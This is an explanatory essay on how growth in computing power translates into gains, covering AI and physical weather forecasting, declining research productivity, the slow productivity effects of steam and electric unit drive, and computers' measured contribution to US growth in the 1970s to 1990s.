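Neural networks reduced the computing needed for each weather forecast. Huawei, Google DeepMind and Nvidia trained networks on ECMWF's archive of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes without solving the physical equations each time. Training takes a lot of computing, but a trained network can then produce forecasts with very little.

ECMWF put its own AI system, AIFS, into regular use alongside its physical model in February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). That July, it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is. The ensemble version runs more than 10 times faster than the physical system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physical model for most variables,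 and its rain forecasts are as good as those the physical model makes up to a day closer to the event.

NOAA has also adopted AI forecasting. It reports that a 16-day forecast from its AI model takes about 0.3% of the computing its main physical model uses (NOAA, 2025). In NOAA's early results, reported by Carrier Management (2026), forecasts from its AI ensemble stay useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than those from its physical ensemble, with 9% of the computing. As TechSpot points out, these figures exclude the computing used to train the AI models.

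NOAA's AI models break sharply with the old relation between computing power and forecast accuracy. On Thompson and colleagues' trend line, cutting computing power to 0.3% of its level, which would undo 14 years of growth at NOAA, would have added about 0.8°F to the error in three-day forecasts. An extra day of warning used to take roughly 26 times the computing power, but NOAA's AI ensemble gained most of a day with less than a tenth of the computing power. The comparison is rough because the old figures cover temperature in NOAA's forecasts and the new ones cover the overall skill of its models.

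Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who did not build the models, compare every official forecast with what the storm later did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead in 2025, while NOAA's main physical model was among the least accurate. In 2026, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones through September 6, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). But DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength.

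The AI models are weaker in some other respects, including forecasts of wind speed. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's AI and physical ensembles with wind speeds measured at more than 9,000 weather stations from July to November 2025. The physical model was substantially better at every range up to 15 days. Statistical corrections for each model's systematic errors removed much of the difference, but the physical model kept an advantage at short range. Its finer grid, with boxes 9 km wide instead of about 30 km, may help it represent local winds.

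Researchers also disagree about forecasts of extreme weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines why comparisons conflict and cites one study that found physical models better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts, and found AI models better at predicting record heat in every region and at every forecast range they considered. They attribute many of the reported weaknesses of AI models to comparisons of single forecasts. A network trained to keep its average error small does best by predicting something near the middle of the possible outcomes, so its single forecast will seldom show a record, while an ensemble can include one among its forecasts.

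Wessel and colleagues make a good case on heat, but their result doesn't cover wind or hurricane strength. The AI models also still depend on physical models. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of current weather that the physical system produces, and the archive used for training came from running a physical model over decades of observations. Decades of growth in computing power therefore helped make the AI method possible, though nobody could have predicted from the line fitted to physical models when it would arrive or how much less computing it would need.

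### When the problem gets harder

Better tools may bring little visible progress if the remaining problems keep getting harder. Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's drilling success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if its computing power had stayed constant, because the company had already drilled the easier sites. They estimate that the actual 70% annual growth in computing power offset about 10 points of that yearly decline, so the success rate should still have fallen by about 4 points a year.

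Those numbers are too large to take literally, since a fall of 14 points a year would take a success rate from 100% to zero in about seven years. Computing power and the difficulty of drilling both rose steadily, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. The analysis also covers only BP. Thompson and colleagues dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

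*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. This trend became known as Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backward. Over the same period, many research tools became far cheaper. The cost of reading DNA fell even faster than computer chips improved, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*.

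Clinical trials are a plausible bottleneck, because faster laboratory work does little for a trial in which doctors must follow patients for years. A new drug also has to improve on the old ones, which stay on the market and become cheaper when their patents expire. Better tools may still have helped despite the trend, since efficiency might have fallen even faster without them. The measure also counts every approved drug equally, whether it cures a common disease or barely improves on an existing treatment.

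The decline in drug research efficiency has paused since Scannell's study, but efficiency remains far below its 1950s level. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023, finds that efficiency has recently stabilized. It treats the improvement as temporary and puts the cost of research and development at more than $3.5 billion per new drug.

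The growth of computing power has become harder to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's report on the first version of the paper, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in every other industry and product they examined.

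A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring research productivity in doublings of chip density. After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so one more doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity has risen almost two-million-fold.

Both calculations are correct, but which one to use depends on what people get from denser chips. If the benefit were proportional to density, the objection would be right, and chip research would be far more productive than it was in the 1970s. But in the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, users gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of computing power, so the doubling is the more sensible unit. Each doubling makes a conventional weather forecast a tenth of a degree more accurate. If doubling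 chip density still doubles computing power, that gain now takes 18 times as much chip research as it did in the early 1970s. Weather agencies pay only a small part of the cost because everyone who buys chips shares it.

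## Steam engines and electric motors

Weather agencies can improve their forecasts soon after installing a faster computer. Factory owners gained much less from the first steam engines and electric motors, and the largest effects on the economy came decades later. Economists class steam, electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies, meaning that they keep improving, have uses in many industries and prompt further inventions. Steam and electricity have much longer records than computing, long enough to compare growth in power with growth in output.

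### Steam's contribution to British growth

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied growth accounting to Britain between 1760 and 1910. He counted steam's contribution as capital deepening plus the saving to the economy as steam power became cheaper.

From 1870 to 1910, income from stationary engines, the kind that drove mills and mine pumps, was 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Capital deepening therefore contributed 0.022 × 3.9%, or 0.09 percentage points a year. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved £37.7 million a year by the end of the period, when 9.66 million horsepower were in use. That saving was 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year when spread over the forty years. The two contributions add up to 0.14 percentage points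 a year.

The table gives his results for all three uses of steam, in percentage points of labor productivity growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

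James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and steam's contribution to growth peaked 80 to 100 years later. Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the decades usually called the industrial revolution. Crafts's growth accounts imply that British output per worker rose by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, a period that includes the peak, and that steam supplied roughly a quarter of that growth.

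Britain's steam power grew from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 9.66 million in 1907, about 1,900-fold, or nearly eleven doublings. Crafts's yearly figures add up to a gain in labor productivity of about 10% from stationary engines by 1910, or roughly 1% per doubling. Railways and steamships bring the total gain to about 29%.

The three uses also peaked at different times. Railways contributed most between 1850 and 1870, steamships mattered mainly after 1870, and the contribution of stationary engines was still rising in the last period. An earlier working paper, Crafts (2003), left out steamships, and its estimate for steam as a whole fell by almost half after 1870, from 0.38 to 0.21 points. With steamships included, the estimate falls by only a quarter. How quickly a technology's contribution seems to decline therefore depends partly on which of its uses the economist counts.

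Crafts rejects the view of some economists that growth slowed in late nineteenth-century Britain because steam was exhausted before electricity was ready. Growth in industrial output per worker did fall, from 1.5% a year to 0.8%, but factories were still adding steam engines quickly. The increase in stationary steam-engine capital per worker contributed 0.39 percentage points a year to industrial productivity growth after 1870, compared with 0.18 points between 1830 and 1870.

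Growth accounting may overstate steam's contribution to growth. Robert Fogel, who studied American railroads, argued that investors would have earned the normal return on something else without the new technology, so only the gain in multifactor productivity should count. Counted this way, steam's peak contribution falls by half, to 0.21 percentage points a year, but the peak still comes between 1850 and 1870.

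The estimates may also give steam too little credit, because they leave out any benefits that spread to other industries without payment. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850. The main inventions in textile machinery, for example, came from people working with other sources of power. The benefits may have been larger later, when the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave factories a smoother flow of power and helped them grow. Including them would probably make the late peak more pronounced.

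### Why steam took so long

The first steam engines burned too much coal to compete well with water wheels, which burned none. The Newcomen engines that preceded Watt's used about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Watt's design cut this to 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines cut it to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and very high-pressure engines cut it to 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Steam only matched water power in Britain in 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s.

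Engineers knew how to build high-pressure steam engines long before most factories used them. They built them early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines needed pumps and coal was very expensive. By the early 1830s, the Cornish engineers' improvements saved £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's mill owners didn't adopt these engines because coal was much cheaper there, the engines would have added fixed costs, and cotton mills needed steady, reliable power. The money cost of steam power in Manchester hardly changed between 1800 and the late 1830s. High-pressure steam became profitable in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into developing it after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel.

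Steamships became profitable on a route only once they could carry enough cargo along with the coal for the voyage. Early ones burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, which left too little room for cargo on long voyages. Coal use per horsepower-hour halved by the early 1850s, again by 1870, and again by 1914. The longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles in 1870, but by the 1890s steamships could sail profitably from Britain to California and the Far East. Cheap steel also helped by making hulls lighter.

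Railways affected the economy more quickly. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of GDP. They contributed more to growth between 1830 and 1850 than stationary engines did in any period. But they arrived sixty years after Watt's patent, and even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most service businesses used hardly any.

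### David's argument from electricity

The economist Paul David's paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made electricity the standard comparison for computing. David began with the puzzle of why growth in multifactor productivity had nearly vanished just as microelectronics, lasers, fiber optics and biotechnology arrived.

David explained why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the 1980s by pointing to a similar delay with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He dated the first central power stations to 1881. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and they took about two more decades to reach 50%. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first stations.

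Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) provides the best evidence on whether electricity caused the surge and why its effects took so long, which the dates alone don't show. It is an engineering history based on what engineers and factory managers wrote at the time.

### From shafts and belts to a motor on each machine

In a factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Estimates of the power lost to friction in the shafting ranged from a third to three-quarters of what the engine supplied. A broken line shaft stopped work in a whole room, and a broken engine stopped work in the whole factory.

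Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through them. Overhead cranes could not operate where shafts and belts were in the way, and oil and dust from the moving parts dirtied the walls and the goods.

Thomas Edison first sold electric power in 1882, and an electric motor probably first drove factory machinery the next year. At first, Devine writes, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement let factories use cheap power from distant rivers but left their interiors unchanged.

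The next arrangement, group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short line shaft. A manufacturer could switch off one department while the others kept running, and could orient each group to suit the building. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Connecticut had shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with line shafts and belts. Group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal than shafts driven directly by steam.

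Unit drive, which came last, gave every machine its own motor. Engineers had two good reasons to hesitate. It often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load. A motor shared by a group only had to handle the group's average load plus a margin, since the machines seldom all ran at full power together. Unit drive also usually cost somewhat more to install.

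But unit drive allowed manufacturers to remove the shafts altogether and redesign the factory around the work:

- They could place machines in the order of production, so workers carried materials over shorter distances.
- Cranes could reach any part of the building, and workers could take portable power tools to a large piece instead of moving the piece.
- Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so new buildings could be lighter and cheaper, and some had skylights.
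- A fault stopped one machine instead of a whole room.
- A growing firm could add a department without rehanging its shafts.

In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same space, machines and number of workers. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor space. S. M. Vauclain of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric driving even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

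Unit drive became common only in the 1920s, although manufacturers may have known of gains that large in 1901. Devine's history gives several reasons for the delay. Few owners were willing to scrap shafts and engines that still worked, so unit drive spread most easily through new factories. Toolmakers also still designed their machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to individual motors. A textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend.

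Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but operators could not easily vary their speed. This mattered less as factories bought more specialized machines, which each needed only a narrow range of speeds.

Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. Factories bought the current for 36% of their motor capacity from utilities in 1909 and for 57% in 1919, generating the rest themselves. The utilities' large steam turbines had lowered the cost of electricity, and small firms that could not afford a power plant could now use motors. These firms also needed advice on using them. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free.

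Some factories never made the change. One shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity

The next table combines Devine's figures for the electric share of power in American factories with the economist John Kendrick's productivity estimates, which Devine reproduces. The growth rates are annual.

| Period | Electric share of factory power | Growth in output per hour | Growth in output per unit of capital |
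|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | From under 5% to about 25% | 1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1909–1919 | From about 25% to 53% | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1919–1929 | From 53% to about 78% | 5.6% | 4.3% |

Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64% while hours worked fell by 5% and the capital stock grew by only 8%, so the increase in capital per hour worked cannot explain the surge. David and the historian Gavin Wright report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (2003) that multifactor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups.

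An acceleration that broad suggests a common cause. In a 1999 version of the paper, David and Wright attributed it to a new kind of factory built around the dynamo, which saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per hour. This fits the last column of the table. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades and began to rise just when manufacturers could produce more in the same floor space.

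But the electric share of factory power rose by about the same amount in each of the three decades, while productivity surged only in the last. Electrification alone can't explain that difference, so the argument depends on unit drive (a separate motor for each machine) having spread mainly in the 1920s.

Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which kind of drive factories used, so Devine inferred the timing of the shift to unit drive from debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities. He also used the ratio of power capacity to capital, which should have risen as unit drive spread because unit drive needs several times as much motor capacity. This ratio rose by 36% between 1919 and 1929 after barely changing for thirty years. It rose by another 36% between 1929 and 1937, when output per hour grew by only 2% a year. Although the Great Depression may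 explain the weaker growth, adding motors did not reliably bring a surge in productivity.

A rough calculation suggests how much electricity could have contributed. Output per hour rose by 72% in the 1920s. At the earlier pace of 1.3% a year it would have risen by 14%, so by 1929 it was about 51% above the old trend. If every factory had changed to unit drive within that decade and gained the 20 to 30% that Crocker reported, that would explain between 44 and 63% of the extra growth, measured in logarithms. The true share was probably lower, because some factories had converted before 1919 and others had not by 1929. Manufacturers who were pleased with their new motors were also more likely to report results. But machines designed for individual motors came later and may have brought larger gains than those of 1901.

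The war might have made output per hour unusually low in 1919, which would exaggerate the growth that followed. This can only be a small part of the explanation, since output per hour grew by 3.3% a year from 1909 to 1929, still more than twice the earlier rate. Electricity was probably a major cause of the surge, but other changes in how factories operated may also have contributed a lot.

### Two accelerations

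The economist Chad Syverson drew a different lesson from the history of electricity, as Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) report in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* After a long delay, electrification brought roughly a decade of fast growth in labor productivity. Growth then slowed and later picked up again.

The same sequence appears in Kendrick's figures for manufacturing. Output per hour grew 5.6% a year from 1919 to 1929, 1.7% from 1929 to 1948, and 3.4% from 1948 to 1953. They cover only one sector, and the years Kendrick chose do not isolate the effects of electricity.

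The computer era had followed the first part of this pattern by the time Syverson wrote. US labor productivity grew slowly from the mid-1970s to 1995, fast from 1995 to 2004, and then at just over 1.5% a year until 2012. The economist Robert Gordon took the slowdown as a sign that the computer revolution was mostly over. Syverson's comparison weakens that inference, because an observer in the 1930s could have wrongly concluded the same about electricity. Byrne and colleagues cited the uneven growth of earlier eras as one reason to consider a second acceleration, in which faster progress in computing would lift productivity growth to about 2.5% a year.

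A single precedent cannot show that a second acceleration is likely. The acceleration after electrification followed a depression and a world war, during which many other technologies improved, so it is hard to say how much of it electricity caused. It is also unclear whether the computer era has had its second acceleration yet. The recent US growth rate of 2.2% a year is about equal to the average since 1889, which Byrne and colleagues put at 2.25%.

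### Electricity in the home

Homes were also slow to get electricity. David reports that only 3% of American homes, and 8% of urban homes, had electric light in 1899. About 40% of Americans lived in urban areas at the time, so urban homes with electric light made up about 3.2% of all homes, and almost no rural homes can have had it.

Lighting and factory motors helped each other spread. People wanted light at night, when most factories were closed, so power stations had spare capacity during the day. Edison's company encouraged manufacturers to buy motors because, as Devine explains, it could supply them with daytime electricity at little extra cost.

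Productivity statistics leave out most of what electricity did for housework, because they count neither unpaid hours nor the clean clothes and cooked meals those hours produce. If a washing machine cuts a family's laundry from ten hours a week to four, the family gains more than 300 hours a year, but official labor productivity does not change. The statistics count only the production and sale of the machine and its electricity as output. Hours of housework are an imperfect measure too, because a family with a washing machine may wash its clothes more often, and neither measure includes the benefit of cleaner clothes.

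### How fast power became cheaper

Steam and electricity both became cheaper far more slowly than computing has. In Crafts's figures, the annual cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £33.5 in 1760 to £20.4 in 1800, £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, before correcting for inflation. That is an eightfold fall, or three halvings, in 150 years. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, the price of computing power falls eightfold in just over five years. Even from 1850 to 1870, when steam power was getting cheaper fastest, its inflation-adjusted cost fell by only about 3.5% a year, or by half every twenty years.

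Electric drive reduced the cost of factory power only modestly. Group drive cut coal use by 20 to 25%, a gain equivalent to about seven to nine months of progress in AI chips. Unit drive sometimes nearly doubled the efficiency with which a factory turned fuel into motion, a gain equivalent to less than two years of that progress.

A serious objection to treating electricity as a guide to computing is that a technology whose price halves every two years might spread to new uses much faster than one whose price halves every twenty. The history of steamships supports this objection, because cheaper power opened new routes to them, and faster improvement would have opened those routes sooner.

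In factories, though, the price of power mattered little. Devine estimates that driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of production costs, probably about a twentieth. Free power would therefore have cut costs by around 5%, much less than the 20 to 30% increases in output that manufacturers reported after installing motors. Most of the benefit came from rearranging the machines, which stood in rows beneath the shafts in the old factories, and free electricity alone would not have changed that layout.

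The rapid fall in computing prices shows up in growth accounting. According to Crafts, information and communications technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, compared with 0.41 points for steam at its peak in Britain. Part of the gap is due to measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has fully done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the quality adjustment adds a little under 0.1 points to the contribution from using the equipment and a similar amount to the contribution from making it. Without the adjustment, computing's contribution would be about 0.5 points, which is still above steam's peak.

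## Business computing in the 1970s and 1980s

American firms first used computers to do their paperwork more cheaply. General Electric ran a factory payroll on one in 1954, and over the next two decades large companies moved billing, inventory and accounts onto mainframes, central machines that served the whole firm. Banks printed account numbers on checks in magnetic ink so machines could sort the checks and update customers' balances. In the early 1960s, American Airlines and IBM built a reservation system that tracked the seats on every flight. Supermarkets began scanning bar codes in 1974.

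Much of the business computing in this period was existing work moved to a new machine. Computers quickly displaced electric calculators and punched-card sorters, as Triplett points out, and programmers at first copied the methods they were replacing. Early programs for statistical regression used shortcuts designed for mechanical calculators, which caused errors in the first or second significant digit even though computers were fast enough to do the calculations properly.

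The first spreadsheet for personal computers went on sale in 1979, and in the 1980s office workers began running their own programs instead of sending work to a computer department. Oliner and Sichel (1994) report in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* that sales of applications for personal computers rose from $2.3 billion in 1987 to $6.8 billion in 1993, even though a change of method in 1991 lowered the count. Word processors brought in $1.0 billion of the 1993 total and spreadsheets $0.8 billion. The share of American workers who used a computer on the job rose from 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989 and 47% in 1993.

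### Which jobs changed

Most computers went to offices, banks and shops. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, divides the private economy into 34 sectors and finds that three of them (trade; finance, insurance and real estate; and other services) had more than 75% of all computer capital in 1991. Factories were slower to adopt computers. In a 1993 Census Bureau survey, a quarter of manufacturing plants used none of 17 advanced technologies, such as computer-aided design and robots.

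The eight sectors that relied most on computers increased their stock of them by nearly 20% a year between 1973 and 1991, while their hours of work grew by less than 3% a year. Hours fell in three of the eight. Computers could save labor, for example by replacing written records that clerks spent a lot of time keeping. But employment in computer and data-processing services grew by 6% a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with about 1.25% for private employment as a whole. Part of the growth in these services came from firms outsourcing work that their own computer departments had done.

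The economist Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work in the late 1980s earned 10 to 15% more than other workers. Employers may have given computers first to people they already paid well, so this doesn't establish that computers made workers more productive. The gap between skilled and unskilled pay was also widening for other reasons. Computers could also reduce the skill a job required, as Triplett suggests they did for bank tellers.

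### Solow's puzzle

Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It bothered him that productivity growth had slowed everywhere even though everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution.

US labor productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year after that, according to the figures Triplett uses. Over 24 years, the first rate doubles output per hour and the second raises it by 30%. Multifactor productivity growth fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%. Issues in Science and Technology gives a fall in labor productivity growth from 3.4% to 1.2%, so the size of the slowdown depends on the data, but nobody disputes that it was large. Most other industrial economies slowed down too.

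Computers can hardly explain why economic growth slowed after 1973, since even in 1980 they made up less than 1% of the value of business equipment and buildings. The economist Zvi Griliches called the slowdown a problem, "but not a computer problem". People often confuse this with the separate question of why computers did not reverse the slowdown, given how quickly firms were buying them.

### How 27.6% growth became 0.16 points

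Oliner, then at the Federal Reserve, and Sichel, at the Brookings Institution, used ordinary growth accounting to estimate how much computers could plausibly have added to growth, weighting computers by their share of income. The table gives their results for private business outside farming. All figures except the income share are in percent or percentage points a year.

| | 1970–79 | 1980–92 | 1970–92 |
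|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 3.42 | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Growth of the computer stock | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Income share of computers (%) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of computers | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Contribution of other capital | 1.18 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Contribution of hours worked | 1.17 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Multifactor productivity | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, so 27.6% means an increase of about 32% a year. At that rate, the stock of computers grew about 430-fold in 22 years, or nearly nine doublings. This growth added about 3.6% to output, or 0.4% per doubling. Other kinds of capital grew by only 3.4% a year but contributed six times as much, because they earned 29% of all income.

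Nobody can observe what an office computer earns, so Oliner and Sichel estimated the income share. They assumed that a firm keeps buying computers until they are as profitable as its other investments. Business capital overall earned about 12.3% a year. A computer also lost 24.3% of its value each year, mostly because better machines came out, so it had to bring in 36.6 cents a year for every dollar it was worth. Other equipment and buildings lost value much more slowly and needed only 15.4 cents. To get the income share, Oliner and Sichel multiplied the value of all business computers by 36.6% and divided the result by output.

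At a discussion of the paper, the economist Gregory Mankiw asked whether the formula, an approximation for small changes, worked for such a huge increase in the stock. Sichel answered that they had calculated each year's contribution separately and averaged the results, so they applied the formula only to changes of about 25%.

Two-thirds of the income from computers went to replacing the value they lost. Oliner and Sichel therefore also calculated the contribution of computers to net output, which is output minus that loss, and got only 0.06 points a year. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary machine that produces $6 trillion of output a year, wears out completely in that year and costs $6 trillion to replace. It would double the measured size of the American economy of the time without making anyone better off.

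The net figure may understate the contribution of computers. Triplett, commenting on the paper, noted that computers hardly deteriorate with age. A three-year-old machine's resale price may have collapsed because firms can buy a better one for less, but it can still run the same payroll. The gross figure of 0.16 avoids this problem and is still small.

The estimated contribution to growth is larger when it includes more than hardware. Between 1987 and 1993, hardware added 0.19 percentage points a year, software 0.16 and the labor of computer staff 0.05, for a total of 0.40. Including communications gear, copiers and scientific instruments brings the total to about 0.5 points for 1987 to 1992. Crafts's figure of 0.68 points for 1974 to 1990 is higher partly because it also counts productivity gains in making the equipment.

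Nordhaus remarked in the same discussion that half a point was more than anyone had attributed to the commonly cited causes of the productivity slowdown, such as oil prices and regulation. Half a point a year is a lot for one group of technologies, even though it is small compared with a 27.6% annual increase in computers.

### What if computers were unusually profitable?

The obvious weakness in this calculation is that it assumes computers earned the same return as everything else. Oliner and Sichel tried four higher estimates of that return, two of which include benefits to other firms. All figures in the table are annual.

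| Source of the higher return | Period | Gross return assumed | Contribution to output | With the normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romer: knowledge spreads between firms | 1970–92 | 74% | 0.32 points | 0.16 points |
| De Long and Summers: equipment and growth across countries | 1970–92 | 58% | 0.25 points | 0.16 points |
| Brynjolfsson and Hitt: survey of large firms | 1987–91 | 81% | 0.35 points | 0.16 points |
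| Krueger: higher pay of computer users | 1984–89 | 61% | 0.38 points | 0.21 points |

The first row uses a deliberately extreme assumption. The economist Paul Romer had suggested that a 1% increase in capital might raise output by 0.7% to 1%, whereas capital's share of income implies about 0.3%. Oliner and Sichel used the 1% figure, which implies that firms capture only 30% of the benefit of their own investments.

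The estimate in Krueger's row is based on the top of his range, a 15% pay gap, and on the assumption that computers caused all of it. The share of workers using computers rose by 12.8 percentage points in five years. Since 15% of 12.8 is 1.92, average productivity would have risen by 1.92% over those years, or 0.38% a year. This is probably too high because it includes the effect of the training that workers needed to use computers.

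The 81% in the third row comes from a 1993 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, two management researchers at MIT. They used an annual survey of 367 large American firms and estimated how each firm's output varied with its computers, other capital and labor. An extra dollar of computer capital was associated with 81 cents of extra output a year. Subtracting the computers' usual loss of value leaves a net return of nearly 57%, more than four times the normal return.

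But the 95% confidence interval for that 81% runs from about 40% to about 120%, and the normal return of 36.6% is just below it. The evidence that firms earned unusual profits on computers was therefore much weaker than the 81% suggests. Well-managed firms may also have bought more computers and produced more for other reasons. ITIF's *Firms earn a 38 percent return* (2018) reports a much later and lower estimate, an average return of 38% on investment in information technology, from a National Bank of Belgium study with unusually detailed data on firms. The two estimates come from different countries and decades and may use different definitions of return.

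If computers were that profitable, it is strange that firms did not buy more of them. Growth in the stock of computers slowed from about 37% a year in the early 1980s to 19% in the late 1980s and 18% in the early 1990s. One possible explanation is that the computers themselves cost less than everything else firms needed to put them to use.

Even in the highest of the four estimates, computers contribute less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. The extra gain from returns above the normal rate is less than 0.2 points in every row of the table. Triplett objected that Solow's puzzle was about multifactor productivity. Oliner replied that the estimates with higher returns address this, because any extra gain from computers would otherwise be counted in multifactor productivity. His reply answers the objection for computers, but it neither explains nor was meant to explain the 1.7-point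 fall in multifactor productivity growth.

### Output that the statistics missed

Griliches thought computers had brought real gains that the statistics missed. More than 70% of private investment in computers went into trade, finance, real estate and other services, where output is hardest to measure. In the national accounts, statisticians assumed that banks' output grew in line with employment, so computers could not raise bank workers' measured productivity.

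According to a comparison of industries in Issues in Science and Technology, labor productivity in manufacturing sectors that came to rely on computers grew 2.8% a year from 1960 to 1973, compared with 3.1% in other manufacturing. From 1990 to 1996, it grew 5.7% a year in the computer-reliant sectors and 2.6% in the others. Outside manufacturing, growth in the later period was nearly the same for heavy computer users (0.9%) as for the rest (0.8%). If computers helped services as much as factories, much of the gain in services must be missing from the statistics.

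The argument depends heavily on that "if". Banks and factories use computers for different things. The computer industry is also a heavy user of computers, and statisticians count a faster machine as more output, so part of the gain in manufacturing may come from making computers rather than using them. The article also found no relation between computer use and growth in multifactor productivity, even among the eight heaviest users. Triplett cites a similar result that includes makers of stone, clay and glass products, whose output is not known to be especially hard to measure.

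Cash machines saved banks roughly nothing, despite their apparently obvious benefits. A machine withdrawal cost the bank about half as much as one from a teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals, in smaller amounts. The gain went to customers, who no longer had to reach the bank during opening hours. Because banks seldom charged for the service, this convenience did not count as output. It also had limits, and one large bank that tried hard to keep customers away from its tellers quickly lost a substantial number of them.

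Airline reservation systems probably worked similarly, with competition passing much of the convenience on to passengers. In *Paradox Lost*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt mention better quality and more variety as gains that national statistics tend to overlook.

Oliner and Sichel supposed that every dollar of measured output from computers came with another, unmeasured dollar, which would double computers' contribution to 0.32 points a year. They also noted that much of what computers helped produce was services that firms sold to other firms. Better bookkeeping at a supplier raises national output only if it makes the final product better or cheaper. Once they excluded services sold to other firms, banking and other financial services apart from insurance made up 3.3% of GDP. Triplett used a wider definition of services and put them at 43% of what the private economy produced for final use, leaving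 out housing, so he thought the potential error was larger.

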